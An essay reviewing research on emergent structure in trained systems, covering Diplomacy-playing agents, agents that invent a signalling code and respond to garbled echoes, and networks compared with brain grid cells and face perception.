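Go and chess are two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The board game Diplomacy has seven players, who compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. All players give orders to their units at the same time, and a unit can support another player's attack or defence. In the no-press version, players can't talk, so they can coordinate only through their moves. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) describes an earlier agent, DipNet, which learned by imitating about 150,000 human games.

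In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA without human games. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible actions in a turn, so a network proposes a small set of them. The program then adds promising variations and looks for an approximate *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. The networks learn from the resulting strategies and values.

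DORA reached superhuman strength in a two-player version, France against Austria. In the seven-player game, an agent's results depended on the other players. One agent built on human data did extremely badly among six copies of DORA, but one copy of DORA also did poorly among six agents built on human data. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that the game probably has several equilibria, and that DORA had reached one that did not fit human play.

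In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least a certain expected result against any opponent. This is why AlphaZero's arbitrary choice between two equally good replies in the Ruy Lopez does no harm. An equilibrium strategy does not give this guarantee in games with more players.

An invented game illustrates the problem. Three players each secretly name one of the others. If two players name each other, they split a prize between them, and otherwise all three share it equally. One group may settle on A and B naming each other. Another may settle on A and C naming each other, while B names C. Both arrangements are equilibria. But if the A from the first group joins the second, A names B, B names C and C names A. No two players name each other, so A gets a third of the prize instead of the half that the same strategy won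 with the partners it had learned with.

Another possible explanation for DORA's poor results among human-like agents is that its training went less well with seven players, where its method is not guaranteed to find an equilibrium. But weak play alone would not explain why six copies of DORA did so well against an agent built on human data. Bakhtin and colleagues also found that a version of their learning algorithm that started from a network trained on human games, and did not search for new actions, easily beat earlier human-derived agents. Human data may therefore have helped by leading training to a compatible convention, as well as by providing general skill.

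Researchers can also use human data throughout training and planning to keep an agent close to human play. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes how a penalty for departing from human play produced agents that predicted human moves at least as well as pure imitation did, and played much better. Let h(a) be the probability that a person chooses action a, and Q(a) the agent's expected score from it. If the other players' behaviour is fixed and the penalty has strength λ, the best compromise is to choose a with probability proportional to

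h(a) e^(Q(a)/λ).

Suppose people choose one action 90% of the time and another 10%. If both actions lead to the same score, the agent also chooses them 90% and 10% of the time, however weak the penalty is. If the rarer action improves the expected score by 0.1 and the penalty weight λ is 0.02, the agent chooses it 94% of the time. The agent therefore follows the human prior when the actions score equally, but a large enough difference in expected score can override that prior.

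Resemblance to human play is therefore ambiguous evidence of where a system's behaviour came from. If the task allows several conventions and a system trained on human games follows the human one, it probably inherited that convention. If systems trained from scratch keep arriving at the same structure as people, the task is a more likely source. For Diplomacy, a direct test would be to have DORA agents trained from different seeds play together. If they also played badly with each other, chance probably determined their conventions, much as it determined the codes of Wu and Xiao's agents. If they played well together but badly with human-like agents, something in DORA's algorithm or architecture probably favours a convention other than the human one.

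## Agents that invent a language

Agents in research on *emergent communication* have a channel for messages, which players of no-press Diplomacy lack, but the messages mean nothing until the agents find a use for them. The simplest version is the Lewis signalling game, named after the philosopher David Lewis. A sender knows something that a receiver needs to know, and both win if the receiver acts correctly on the sender's signal. Any code works as long as both players use it.

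In Wu and Xiao's coordination game, agents invent a language. They argue that the agents start without language, so any structure that appears comes from the demands of the task and not from human language. Their evidence that human language didn't cause the structure is much stronger than their evidence that the task's demands did.

### A game of hidden states

Two agents play for ten steps. Each agent has a private state, which is 0, 1 or 2, and a context, which is a number from 0 to 5. It sees its context throughout the game but its private state only at the first step. At every step it sends one token, which its partner receives one step later, and takes two actions, one concerning its own state and one concerning its partner's. The correct action is

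(s + c + t) mod 3,

where s is the state that the action concerns, c is the acting agent's own context, t is the number of the step, and "mod 3" means the remainder after division by 3. Suppose that at step 3 an agent has context 4 and state 1, and its partner has state 2. The correct action for its own state is (1 + 4 + 3) mod 3 = 2, and for its partner's state it is (2 + 4 + 3) mod 3 = 0. The agent can work out the first answer alone if it remembers its state. It can work out the second only if its partner has told it something. The sum itself is arbitrary, and its purpose is to stop agents from doing well by repeating one action.

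Each agent has its own recurrent network with 128 units. The network's activity at one step is part of its input at the next, so it can carry information forward. It outputs a message and the two actions. No part of the network represents the agent itself, and the reward doesn't depend on which token stands for which state.

In the main version of the experiment, agents also have the echo line. A message can get garbled on the way, meaning a random token replaces it. The partner then receives the wrong token, and the echo returns that same token to the sender, so the sender can tell what was delivered. Training goes through four phases.

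| Phase | Training updates | What earns the reward | Messages garbled | Cost of a message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,000 to 18,000 | Each correct action | None | None |
| 2 | 4,000 to 8,000 | Only two correct actions together | None | None |
| 3 | 12,000 | Only two correct actions together | Rising to 25% | Rising to 0.005 |
| 4 | The rest of 60,000 | Only two correct actions together | 25% | Rising to 0.025 |

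A pair leaves the first phase early if both kinds of action are correct at least 85% of the time and the messages have begun to specialise. Otherwise it moves on when the phase reaches its maximum length. The two agents share the reward, but the penalty for sending a message applies only to the sender. An agent that stays silent for a whole game loses 0.05.

Learning this way is slow. One run takes about seven hours on a single processor and about 3.9 billion games, although a game can start from only 324 combinations of states and contexts.

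### Signals about the sender, and memory

After training, agents choose the right action for their partner's state 91.1% of the time. When Wu and Xiao replace all messages with silence, accuracy falls to 33.3%, the rate expected from guessing. Agents choose the right action for their own state 97.5% of the time, with or without messages.

Wu and Xiao call a token self-referring, or *indexical*, if it meets three conditions. It must carry far more information about the sender's state than about the partner's:

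I(m; s_self) ≫ I(m; s_other).

Here I is *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing the token m reduces uncertainty about a state. The code must also be the same in every context, and the pair must do worse when the messages are removed. This definition is modeled on the word "I". The philosopher David Kaplan distinguished the rule for "I", that it always refers to the speaker, from the person it refers to on a given occasion. The agents' code likewise has a fixed rule, but what it conveys changes with the sender.

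The definition is easy to meet. A wireless thermometer that reports to a heating system meets all three conditions, since its signal depends on its own temperature, follows one rule and improves the heating. The agents also have no separate token for "I". Each token stands for a whole message, such as "I am in state 2", because the receiver already knows who sent it. Wu and Xiao suggest that three or more agents on a shared channel without sender labels would need to signal separately who is speaking and what state they are in. They leave that experiment to future work.

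Agents in this game signal their own states, which is unsurprising because a sender sees its own state directly and its partner needs that information but can't see it. The sender knows its partner's state only second-hand, and the partner already knows it. Wu and Xiao make this point themselves and present the signals as groundwork for their main finding.

The task explains why the agents develop a code, but which code they develop is a matter of chance. Wu and Xiao ran the test that would settle the question about DORA, pairing senders with receivers from other training runs. Across 90 such pairings, messages improved performance by only 0.001 on average, and in 51 of them they made it worse. A receiver that receives an unfamiliar code maps the token to the wrong state, which can be worse than getting no message.

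The code also generalises better than the actions. When Wu and Xiao gave agents three contexts that had never occurred in training, messages still conveyed the sender's state, and probes could read the partner's state from the receiver's activity. But the agents' actions were no better than chance, because each context has its own input to the network and training had never used the new ones. The agents had learned what to do in the six training contexts but had not learned the rule for the sum.

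The second finding is that the agents remember their own states. A probe on an agent's activity identifies the agent's own state perfectly at all ten steps, although the agent saw it only at the first. The probe cannot identify the partner's state at first (33.4%), but does so almost perfectly two steps later (99.9%), after messages have arrived. An agent needs to remember its own state because every step requires an action that depends on it. A recurrent network with random weights might also retain its first input for a while, so the same probe on an untrained copy would show how much of the memory comes from training.

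### The response to a garbled echo

Wu and Xiao consider their main finding to be that an agent becomes more likely to speak after an echo that doesn't match what it meant to say. In ordinary play, a garbled echo raised the sender's chance of speaking at the next step by an average of 11.8 percentage points. The chance rose in all ten runs, though by only 1.4 points in one. The partner, which received the same garbled token, showed no such change (0.1 points).

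The response depends on the echo, not on what the partner does. It stays the same (0.117) when the sender receives nothing from its partner, and disappears when the echo line is silenced. The timing is also consistent with this. Garbling happens after an agent has computed its activity for a step, so the agent's activity can't reflect it until the next step. A probe for garbling is right 93% of the time one step later, but at the step itself it does no better than always predicting "not garbled".

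Wu and Xiao conclude that the agent detects a mismatch by comparing the echo with the token it meant to send, rather than the token that actually went out. A probe of the agent's activity identifies the intended token with perfect accuracy, but identifies the token that went out only 75% of the time. Wu and Xiao also compared two interventions. In one, they replaced the token on its way, so the echo correctly returned the wrong token. In the other, they delivered the right token and garbled only the echo. Each intervention raised the agent's chance of speaking by 0.141.

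This comparison is weaker evidence than Wu and Xiao take it to be. The echo is the agent's only source of information about what went out, so its inputs at the next step are the same under both interventions and it cannot respond differently. A further test with the probe is more informative. The agent might react to tokens that are unusual for it rather than to a mismatch, so Wu and Xiao drew the wrong tokens from those the agent was likely to send. The probe still detected garbling 87% of the time, against 66% when they scored it on shuffled labels, so the activity does carry information about the mismatch itself.

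When Wu and Xiao replaced a token on its way, agents that spoke at the next step sent the replacement 39% of the time and the intended token only 5% of the time. Random choice among the seven tokens would give 14% for each. This is puzzling, because agents correcting an error would be expected to repeat the intended token. It seems that an agent's intention affects whether it speaks and the echo affects what it says.

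### Three replacements for the echo

In the first control, the train-time ablation, ten pairs trained with a silent echo line. They never formed the response, although they communicated almost as well as the other pairs.

But the ablation removes more than the link between the echo and the agent's last message. A network trained with a silent line has never received anything but silence through it, so when researchers test the network by sending tokens down the line, the input is unfamiliar. The network may fail to respond for that reason, and not because it had no chance to learn from its own messages.

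A yoked control deals with this problem. In these ten runs, the line carries the token that the same agent sent at the same step of a different game. The tokens have the same frequencies and share of silences as a real echo, and they form a coherent stream from one game. Before they saw the results, Wu and Xiao decided that the control would count as negative if the response was at most 20% of the response with a real echo and did not consistently exceed the response to a change in the partner's message. A negative verdict also required ten runs.

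For this test, the researchers always forced a mismatch and read the probability of speaking directly from the network, which makes the responses larger than in ordinary play. A mismatch raised the probability of speaking by 0.2306 with a real echo and by 0.0000017 with the yoked line.

The last replacement tests whether agents need a channel reserved for their own messages. In five *broadcast* runs, each agent receives its own token and its partner's, in random order and without labels.

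| What the agent receives besides its partner's message | Runs | Gain from communication | Response to a change in its own token | Response to a change in its partner's token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own last message | 10 | 0.542 | 0.2306 | −0.0006 |
| Silence | 10 | 0.524 | 0.000007 | −0.0029 |
| Its own message from another game | 10 | 0.525 | 0.0000017 | 0.0009 |
| Its own last message, mixed with its partner's | 5 | 0.522 | 0.2351 | 0.0703 |

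Communication increases the accuracy of actions concerning the partner by a similar amount in every row, so general weakness can't explain why two of the conditions show no response.

The yoked control is a much better comparison than silence, and agents fail differently under the two. Wu and Xiao measured how far an agent's activity moves when the token on the extra line changes. The distance is 1.77 with a real echo, 0.50 with a silent line, and 0.09 with a yoked line. The networks trained in silence probably react a little because training never adjusted their random initial weights for those tokens. The yoked networks learned to ignore the line over billions of games in which it was useless.

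The negative result is not surprising, because any learner should come to ignore a useless input. It is useful because it shows that the agents respond only to an input line that carries information about the current game. Neither the presence of a busy line nor the frequencies of its tokens can explain the response.

Even with this control, an agent might be tracking what its partner received rather than monitoring itself. A real echo carries information about both the agent's own message and what the partner received, because the same garbling affects the echo and the partner's copy. The yoked line removes both kinds of information. Researchers could separate them by training agents with an echo that is garbled independently of the message. This echo would still carry information about the agent's own message but would no longer reveal whether the partner had received it. If agents ignored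 it, the name "self-monitoring" would be hard to defend.

The broadcast result is the more impressive of the two, because the agents had to learn which token was theirs. But this version of the game also requires them to tell the two tokens apart, since an agent that confuses them can't use its partner's message. An agent might do this by comparing each token with what it meant to send, or just by learning which tokens each of the two agents tends to use. Wu and Xiao mention both possibilities and don't claim to know which rule the agents learned.

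### Whether the response helps

An agent that speaks after a mismatch might be doing something useful or might have picked up a habit with no benefit. To test this, Wu and Xiao forced a mismatch, let the sender produce its next message, and then changed only the copy that reached the partner. The partner received the real message, silence, or a token that the same sender had used in another game. The *repair value* is the effect of this replacement after a mismatch minus its effect after an ordinary message, since any message may be worth something.

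When the mismatch came at step 2, the real message improved the accuracy of the partner's actions by an average of 0.075 compared with silence and 0.079 compared with the token from another game. Both values were positive in all ten runs, but the repair value against the token from another game varied widely, from below 0.007 in three runs to 0.189 in the best run.

Part of the repair value also doesn't depend on detecting the mismatch. With garbling at its training level, the value is 0.111 for agents with a real echo. It is still about 0.06 for agents with a yoked or silent line, which don't respond to mismatches. An ordinary update helps a partner more when the partner has just received a wrong token, even if the sender hasn't detected the error. Roughly half of the repair value may therefore come from continuing to communicate.

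Agents also differ between runs in how much they use the response during ordinary play. After a garbled echo, they speak more than 20% of the time in three runs, between 9.4% and 9.7% in five, and less than 2% in two. Runs with a stronger response tend to have a higher repair value (correlation 0.89). Agents in all ten runs respond to a forced mismatch, so Wu and Xiao prefer to describe a continuous range rather than three types. Agents in every run seem able to detect a mismatch, but how much they use this ability depends on the seed.

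Five new runs tested whether the response is a fixed reflex. In these runs, an agent's private state sometimes changed mid-game, after it had already sent messages about the old one. The change alone raised the chance of speaking by 0.523. When there was also a mismatch, the sender almost always sent the token it would have sent without one, rather than repeating its old message or copying the echo. The probability was 0.999 in cases where these options differed.

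This rules out a mechanism that merely repeats things, but it isn't strong evidence of self-monitoring. The agents had strong reasons to report the change whether or not an echo went wrong. A mismatch raised their chance of speaking only from 0.907 to 0.914, though it had little room to rise. Wu and Xiao note that a network that nearly always chose the same message for a given state would produce the same result if the echo had little influence on it.

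### What the runs compare

These agents had no human text to copy. In Lorenz's terms, the reward couldn't have supplied the code either, because it depends only on whether actions were correct and can't convey what a token means.

Showing that the task produced the structure requires comparing runs with the task demand to runs without it. Wu and Xiao's experiment doesn't allow this comparison, because agents in every condition must act on a state they can't see. The agents also have no human language in any condition, so all the runs belong to one of the four combinations of task demand and human prior, and the experiment doesn't measure what human language would have done. It varies the feedback that agents receive, so it measures the effect of the echo.

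An agent without information about its partner can't do better than one in three, so any pair that does better must be exchanging that information through its signals. But the game doesn't require the response to a mismatch, since agents without an echo score nearly as well. Wu and Xiao agree that neither the task nor the architecture alone predicts this response. They attribute it to the echo, which they call an *environmental affordance*, a feature of the surroundings that an agent can use.

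That is hard to reconcile with their statement that structures emerge from "task pressure alone". The task produced the response if it includes the echo, the garbling and the penalty for speaking, but not if it is only to act correctly on two states. The echo probably made the response possible, and the reward favored it.

The response is strongest when speaking again helps most, which is indirect evidence that the reward mattered. When Wu and Xiao force a mismatch at step 1, the chance of speaking rises by 0.36 and the repair value is 0.25. At step 3, when the partner has usually worked out the sender's state, the figures are only 0.026 and 0.011. Researchers could test this directly by training ten more pairs with a real echo but letting each agent see its partner's state. If the response disappears, the demand for communication was part of its cause. At seven hours a run, the test would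 take about three days on one processor.

Wu and Xiao expect critics to say that the agents merely learned to use an input that the designers had supplied. They reply that the environment supplies the echo and the shared reward gives the agents a reason to use it, but that the agents learn to keep a record of what they meant to send, to distinguish their own message from their partner's, and to choose what to say next. They also address the comparison with a thermostat, which likewise compares a reading with a target and acts on the difference. A person sets the thermostat's target and decides what it means, whereas the agents compare the echo with a message of their own, in a code that nobody specified.

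The reply rebuts the charge that the designers built the mechanism in. Two of the three parts rest on good evidence. The yoked and broadcast runs support the distinction between messages, and the changing states support the choice of what to say. But a learned mechanism can still depend on conditions that someone chose to bring it out. The reward, the penalty for speaking and the order of the first two phases are the same in all four feedback conditions, so nobody knows whether the response would appear without them. Wu and Xiao call the human influence minimal, but only further ablations could measure it.

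### Codes unlike human language

If a task could produce everything interesting about language, agents that invent codes should often arrive at something resembling language. Wu and Xiao say that whether this happens is disputed, and they cite, among other papers, Satwik Kottur and colleagues' 2017 *Natural language does not emerge 'naturally' in multi-agent dialog*.

Much of the dispute is about *compositionality*, which means that the meaning of an expression follows from the meanings of its parts. Galke, Ram and Raviv (2024), in *What makes a language easy to deep-learn?*, illustrate it with the English "white horse", which anyone who knows both words can understand. The German word for the same animal, "Schimmel", has no part that means "white" or "horse". People who learn a compositional language can describe things they have never described before. But earlier research on invented codes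 had found no link between how compositional a code was and how well the networks using it handled new cases, unless researchers intervened to create one.

One possible explanation is that networks don't benefit from compositional structure. Galke and colleagues tested this by teaching them languages instead of having them invent one. They used ten small languages that groups of people had made up in an earlier experiment to describe four shapes moving in various directions. In the least structured languages, the labels for one shape moving in two directions could be as different as "kuim" and "goom". In the most structured, such labels shared a part, as in "fest-ii" and "fest-ui". The learners were people, 1,000 recurrent networks that started from random weights, and the language model GPT-3.5, which saw examples in its prompt.

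People, GPT-3.5 and recurrent networks all named unfamiliar scenes more consistently with the language they had learned when that language was more structured. The models' labels were also more like people's. For one scene in a fairly structured language, a person and GPT-3.5 both produced "muif-i", and a recurrent network produced "muif-a". For a scene in an unstructured language, the three answers were "kokoke", "tik-tik" and "seefe". The recurrent networks also agreed more with one another when their language was more structured.

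Unlike Wu and Xiao's experiment, this one includes both a learner with a human language prior and one without. Structure helped both, so the advantage does not require training on human text. Comparing the sizes of the effect would not show what the prior adds, because GPT-3.5 and the recurrent networks also differ in architecture, size and way of learning. People invented all the languages, so the structure itself came from humans, and the networks contributed only the ability to benefit from it.

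Networks can therefore find compositional languages easier to learn and yet fail to invent them, or fail to benefit when they do. According to a popular theory of human language, patterns that are easy to learn survive as languages pass from one generation of learners to the next. This pressure may be missing when two agents train together from start to finish, because they never have to teach their code to a newcomer. The agents may also have so much capacity that they can memorise a separate signal for everything. Wu and Xiao cite research by Cinjon Resnick and colleagues which found that compositional codes arise only when the channel is wide enough for agents to combine parts and the networks are small enough that they need to.

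Researchers can get more human-like codes by adding such limits. Mathieu Rita and colleagues, for example, obtained efficient codes by penalizing the speaker for long messages and having the listener guess as early as possible. Adding a feature doesn't always move a code towards human language, though. When Mitja Nikolaus let receivers signal that they had not understood, agents handled new cases better but their codes became less compositional. As with the echo, what emerges depends on what the system is equipped to do. Olaf Lipinski and colleagues found that agents refer to time only if their architecture has particular features.

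These limits make it harder to say what counts as the task. A researcher who penalizes long messages usually knows that human languages tend to be economical, and may keep adjusting the penalty until the agents' codes are economical too. In that case, human knowledge enters through the reward. But speaking takes effort for people too, so a game with no penalty for talking may leave out a demand that helped to shape human language. The solution is to report the result with its comparison. "Agents use shorter messages when long ones are penalized" describes the effect of a demand, however the researcher thought of it, while "Economical language emerges from communication" leaves out the condition that produced the result.

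### Letting human language in

An experiment can measure the influence of human language only if some of its agents have it. Wu and Xiao decided not to include any, because they would then no longer know where the agents' self-reference came from. They also prefer to start from nothing rather than remove all talk of consciousness from a language model's training text, since some of it would probably remain.

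Their caution is reasonable for agents whose self-reference is supposed to be free of human influence, but it doesn't apply to a comparison group that is meant to have that influence. They discuss a method by Huao Li and colleagues that could serve as a starting point. It rewards agents for messages that resemble those a language model would send in the same situation. Researchers could add this reward in half of the runs and vary its weight to control the amount of human influence. The game would need a richer channel, because comparing one of seven arbitrary tokens with an English sentence makes little sense.

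In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents play a Lewis signalling game in which they could coordinate on a code only through their history of play. The researchers describe this as inventing a language "from scratch", but only the code is new. The agents inherit the idea of a code, and probably also the idea that each symbol should be used consistently for one meaning. Talebirad and colleagues studied the role of the agents' memory, and their title credits its architecture with driving the emergence of language. Their agents have the human prior and Wu and Xiao's don't, but comparing the two studies can't isolate the prior's effect. The games, the networks and the way the agents learn also differ, so any difference in the codes could come from those.

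For Wu and Xiao, one of the most important open questions is whether language models in a setting like theirs would develop the same structures as agents without language. They would take a match as evidence that the task is responsible. But showing that a task can produce a structure in one system does not show that it caused the structure in another. A language model that resends its message after a garbled echo may have learned to do so from the game, or from the many people in its training text who repeated themselves when misheard. A difference between the two kinds of agents would be easier to interpret. If language models responded to a garbled echo from their first game, before any reward could have taught them to, the response could not have come from the demands of that game.

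## Networks trained on one task and compared with brains

Neuroscientists also use trained networks to study where a structure came from, but the structure is in a brain. They can't raise a child who has never seen a face or heard music, but they can train a network without either. If networks develop a feature of brains only when trained on a certain task, that task may be the reason brains have the feature. Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs set out this reasoning in *Using artificial neural networks to ask 'why' questions of minds and brains* (2023). Grasse and Tata apply the framework to hearing in *Musical Training, but not Mere Exposure to Music, Drives the Emergence of Chroma Equivalence* (2026), and list the four things a researcher can vary: the training data, the architecture, the learning algorithm and the objective.

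The longest dispute over such an inference concerns grid cells. The networks learned from simulated movements, without any human data, but the researchers who designed their training already knew how grid cells fire in the brain.

### Grid cells and path integration

A *grid cell* is a neuron that fires when an animal is at any of many places that form a regular lattice of triangles across the floor. Researchers call the lattice hexagonal because each place has six nearest neighbours. Grid cells lie in the entorhinal cortex, which sends signals to the hippocampus. The hippocampus contains *place cells*, which each fire at one place or at several places that form no regular pattern. Grid cells come in groups called modules, and the lattices of all cells in a module have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted by different amounts. A rodent has a handful of modules with different spacings.

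*Path integration* means keeping track of one's position by adding up one's own movements, as people do when they cross a room in the dark. In *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, Dorrell and Whittington (2026) explain why grid cells suit this task. When the animal takes a step north, activity moves from one cell to the cell in the same module whose lattice lies one step further north, wherever the animal is. They also cite evidence that damage to the grid system impairs path integration. Reviewers objected that experiments on rodents can hardly isolate path integration from other abilities, and Dorrell and Whittington agreed that they had overstated this evidence.

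In 2018, two teams reported that networks trained to path-integrate develop units resembling grid cells. Cueva and Wei reported this in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks to perform spatial localization*. Banino and colleagues, in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, wrote that such units "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate".

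Neither network matched the brain well. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, point out that Cueva and Wei's lattices were square, and found that Banino and colleagues' units scored no higher on a standard measure of gridness than smoothed random noise. Their own recurrent network receives the animal's velocity and must output the activity of simulated place cells. It developed regular hexagonal grids after they stopped its units from having negative activity and gave each simulated place cell a *surround*, a ring around its preferred place where the cell's activity drops below the resting level.

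### What 11,000 networks learned

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete examined how often path integration leads to grid cells. They trained more than 11,000 networks to track position in a simulated square arena 2.2 metres wide, varying the architecture, the type of unit, the optimiser, the seed and the form in which the network had to output its position. They counted a network as having learned the task if its error was below 10 cm, and as possibly having grid cells if at least one unit had a high grid score. Nearly 90% of the networks learned the task, but only about 10% of those had a grid-like unit, according to the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022).

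The 10% figure depends on which settings Schaeffer and colleagues tested. They concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids before, so the figure should overestimate the chance that an arbitrary network would develop grids. The differences between forms of output are more informative, because most networks learned the task whichever form they used.

| What the network had to output | Grid-like units |
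|---|---|
| Two coordinates | None |
| A distance and an angle | None |
| Place cells with a simple bump of activity | None beyond what smoothed noise gives |
| Place cells with a surround, various strengths | Rare |
| Place cells with a surround that balances the centre | Often, at suitable widths |
| The same, with several bumps of varying width per cell | None |

A surround is so important because it makes the target itself favour a repeating pattern. Suppose a place cell's target activity, when the animal is at distance d from its preferred place, is a narrow bump minus a broad one:

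a exp(−d²/2σ²) − b exp(−d²/2s²σ²).

Here σ is the width of the centre, s is how many times wider the surround is, and a and b are the heights of the two bumps. Any such shape is a sum of waves across the floor. The amount of each wave is proportional to

a exp(−σ²k²/2) − bs² exp(−s²σ²k²/2),

where k is 2π divided by the wavelength. Without a surround, only the first term remains. It is largest at k = 0, which corresponds to uniform activity with no pattern at all. If the surround balances the centre, so that a = s²b, the uniform part disappears and waves of an intermediate length dominate. A network that has to reproduce the target with little activity does best to build its own units from those waves, and three of them at 60 degrees to one another make a hexagonal lattice.

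The researchers therefore also choose the grid's spacing. At the settings that worked best (σ = 12 cm and s = 2), the dominant wavelength in this formula is about 78 cm, and halving σ halves the wavelength. The spacing in the trained networks also increased with the width of the target. Almost every network formed only one module, whereas the brain has several.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that an essential detail was missing from the published descriptions. Earlier papers described two bumps of equal height, but the code scaled both bumps to the same total so that they balanced. With equal heights, the networks formed no grids. Even when they varied the heights within the range where theory allows grids, only one of 1,086 runs did better than networks trained on the original code's target. Two other runs with the same settings as that one but different random seeds did poorly.

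Real place cells have fields of different sizes, and many have several fields. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the simulated place cells these properties, the networks tracked position just as well, but the grids disappeared. Many networks do path integration accurately without grids, so it is hard to argue that the task forces a network to form them.

### The experiment with the task left out

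Sorscher and colleagues had already run the most useful comparison, training three very different networks on three versions of the problem. Two of the networks path-integrate, meaning they compute the animal's position from its movements. The third is a single-layer network that receives place-cell activity directly, so it doesn't need to path-integrate.

| Simulated place cells | Constraint | Pattern in all three networks |
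|---|---|---|
| Broad bumps without a surround | None | Square grids |
| Bumps with a surround | None | Irregular, roughly repeating patterns |
| Bumps with a surround | No negative activity or no negative weights | Hexagonal grids |

The third network in effect removes the task demand, and hexagonal grids still form. Changing the simulated place cells, however, changes the pattern in all three networks. Sorscher and colleagues conclude that the networks share a smaller problem: encoding position so that one layer of connections can efficiently turn it into place-cell activity. This is also a demand, but a different one from path integration. Whether it explains the brain's grid cells depends on whether real place cells have the surround that the theory requires, and the evidence so far suggests they don't.

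The two groups then argued about how fragile the result is. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that hexagonal grids appear robustly under the conditions their theory specifies, but not under others. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) answered in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* that this confirms their own point, because the theory describes the training target and would apply without path integration.

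Schaeffer and colleagues also disputed the claim of robustness. The reply had shown grids at target widths from 11 to 13 cm in networks with 4,096 units. When they repeated their own sweep from 8 to 20 cm in networks of that size, grids again depended heavily on the width. The reply also included new code that produced square lattices from simple bumps without a surround, using a more elaborate network and randomly switching off half of a layer's units during training. When Schaeffer and colleagues switched off fewer units or changed the optimiser, the lattices disappeared while path integration remained good.

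Much of the remaining disagreement is about emphasis. Schaeffer and colleagues complain that the highlights, summary and introduction of the 2023 paper credit path integration and leave out the surround. The short description on the paper's first page does call the surround essential, but someone who read only the highlights would still get the cause wrong.

### What path integration may contribute

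The single-layer network's grids differ from those in the brain. Dorrell and Whittington report that the orientations of such grids fall into two groups 30 degrees apart, a pattern that nobody has observed in animals. Recurrent networks that path-integrate with the same kind of target form grids that share one orientation, as the cells of a real module roughly do. Path integration may therefore explain the shared orientation, even though it doesn't explain the hexagons. But the networks also differ in architecture, which could account for the difference instead. A better control would be a recurrent network that received its true position at every step and so had nothing to integrate.

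Several modules of grid cells appear only when the training objective rewards a network for telling apart positions it still confuses, but not for further separating positions that are already distinct. Dorrell and Whittington know of two models, their own and one by Schaeffer and colleagues, that produce several modules without having them built in. They conclude that grid cells result from combining path integration, a code that separates positions in this way, and biological limits such as neural activity that is low and can't be negative.

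A reviewer objected more generally to this kind of research because modellers often use a network both to find the settings that produce grid cells and to support a claim about what grid cells are for. Searching for those settings biases the network towards the result that is supposed to support the claim. Dorrell and Whittington answered that nearly every theory has parameters, and that a theory which works only for certain values is simply correct only within that range.

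Their answer is adequate for a theory that aims to describe grid cells, but not for the claim that a task causes them, because settings chosen to produce grids can't also be independent evidence that the task produces them. The neuroscientist Kenneth Harris, who took no part in the 2022 study, made a similar point when he told the McGovern Institute that reproducing a known result is less impressive than predicting a new one, because a network has so many parameters to adjust.

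The way researchers count grid cells adds to the uncertainty. In the main run of *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, lowering the required grid score from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the number of grid-like units from 58 to 542. The number also varied across ten runs that differed only in their seeds, which averaged 30 grid-like units with a standard deviation of 19. The number of place-like units in those runs hardly varied, averaging 299 with a standard deviation of 5.

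### Whether the network uses its grids

A network with grid-like units may not use them for path integration. Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023), in *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells are responsible for path integration*, trained Sorscher and colleagues' network in three environments and then removed units from it. Removing the units with the highest grid scores impaired path integration about as much as removing random units. Removing units from a group of 604 that mostly respond in parallel bands across the floor did far more damage, and the network lost the ability almost entirely once 200 of them were gone.

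Dorrell and Whittington describe a later explanation by Chu and colleagues, in which the network splits movement across the floor into two one-dimensional problems and solves each with band-like units. It then combines these units into grids because the training target rewards grids. In the best-supported models of the brain, by contrast, the grid cells themselves integrate movement, with help from cells that respond to both a grid and a direction of movement. Recorded connections between such cells fit these models, but no one has reported the same mechanism in a trained network.

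High overall similarity to brain recordings wouldn't be conclusive either. Nayebi and colleagues (2021) used the activity of path-integrating networks to predict recordings from the entorhinal cortex of mice, and the predictions were almost as good as those from other mice. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the networks' activity varies in many independent ways, which gives the statistical fit more signals to combine. They found that such networks did score higher, and two other groups found the same relation in monkey vision and human hearing. Schaeffer and colleagues couldn't test their suspicion directly because the code for the original analysis wasn't public.

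### Recognising faces

Research on face perception comes closer to changing one thing at a time. People are much worse at recognising upside-down faces than upright ones, and the drop is larger than for most other objects. They are also worse at recognising faces of a race they have seen less often. Psychologists have long debated whether such effects reveal a mechanism built especially for faces.

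*Behavioral signatures of face perception emerge in deep neural networks optimized for face recognition* (Dobs, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) compared networks trained to tell individual faces apart with networks trained to sort objects into categories, using untrained networks as a baseline. The face-trained networks judged the similarity of faces much as people do. Like people, they were also much less accurate on upside-down faces and less accurate on faces from less familiar races. The object-trained networks did not show these patterns.

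Object-trained networks are also trained on fewer faces, which could explain the difference. To test this, Dobs and colleagues trained another network on objects and on as many faces as the face-trained network, but only to detect that a picture showed a face. It didn't develop the effects either. Exposure to faces is therefore not enough to produce the effects, and training a network to tell faces apart makes a difference.

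Researchers trained two more networks to test whether the inversion effect is specific to faces. One learned to tell cars apart and was worse at recognising upside-down cars than upright ones. The other learned to tell upside-down faces apart and was worse with upright faces. The effect thus seems to arise when a network learns to distinguish similar things that it always sees the same way up.

The network's difficulty with upside-down faces depends on the data as well as the task, because photographers nearly always hold the camera so that faces are upright. The effect of race also depends on the data, since it reflects the mix of faces in the training photographs. People took and labelled those photographs, so this isn't a prior-minimal design. But the labels identify only who is in each picture, not which faces are harder to recognise, so the network had to acquire its weakness with upside-down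 faces from its task and its pictures.

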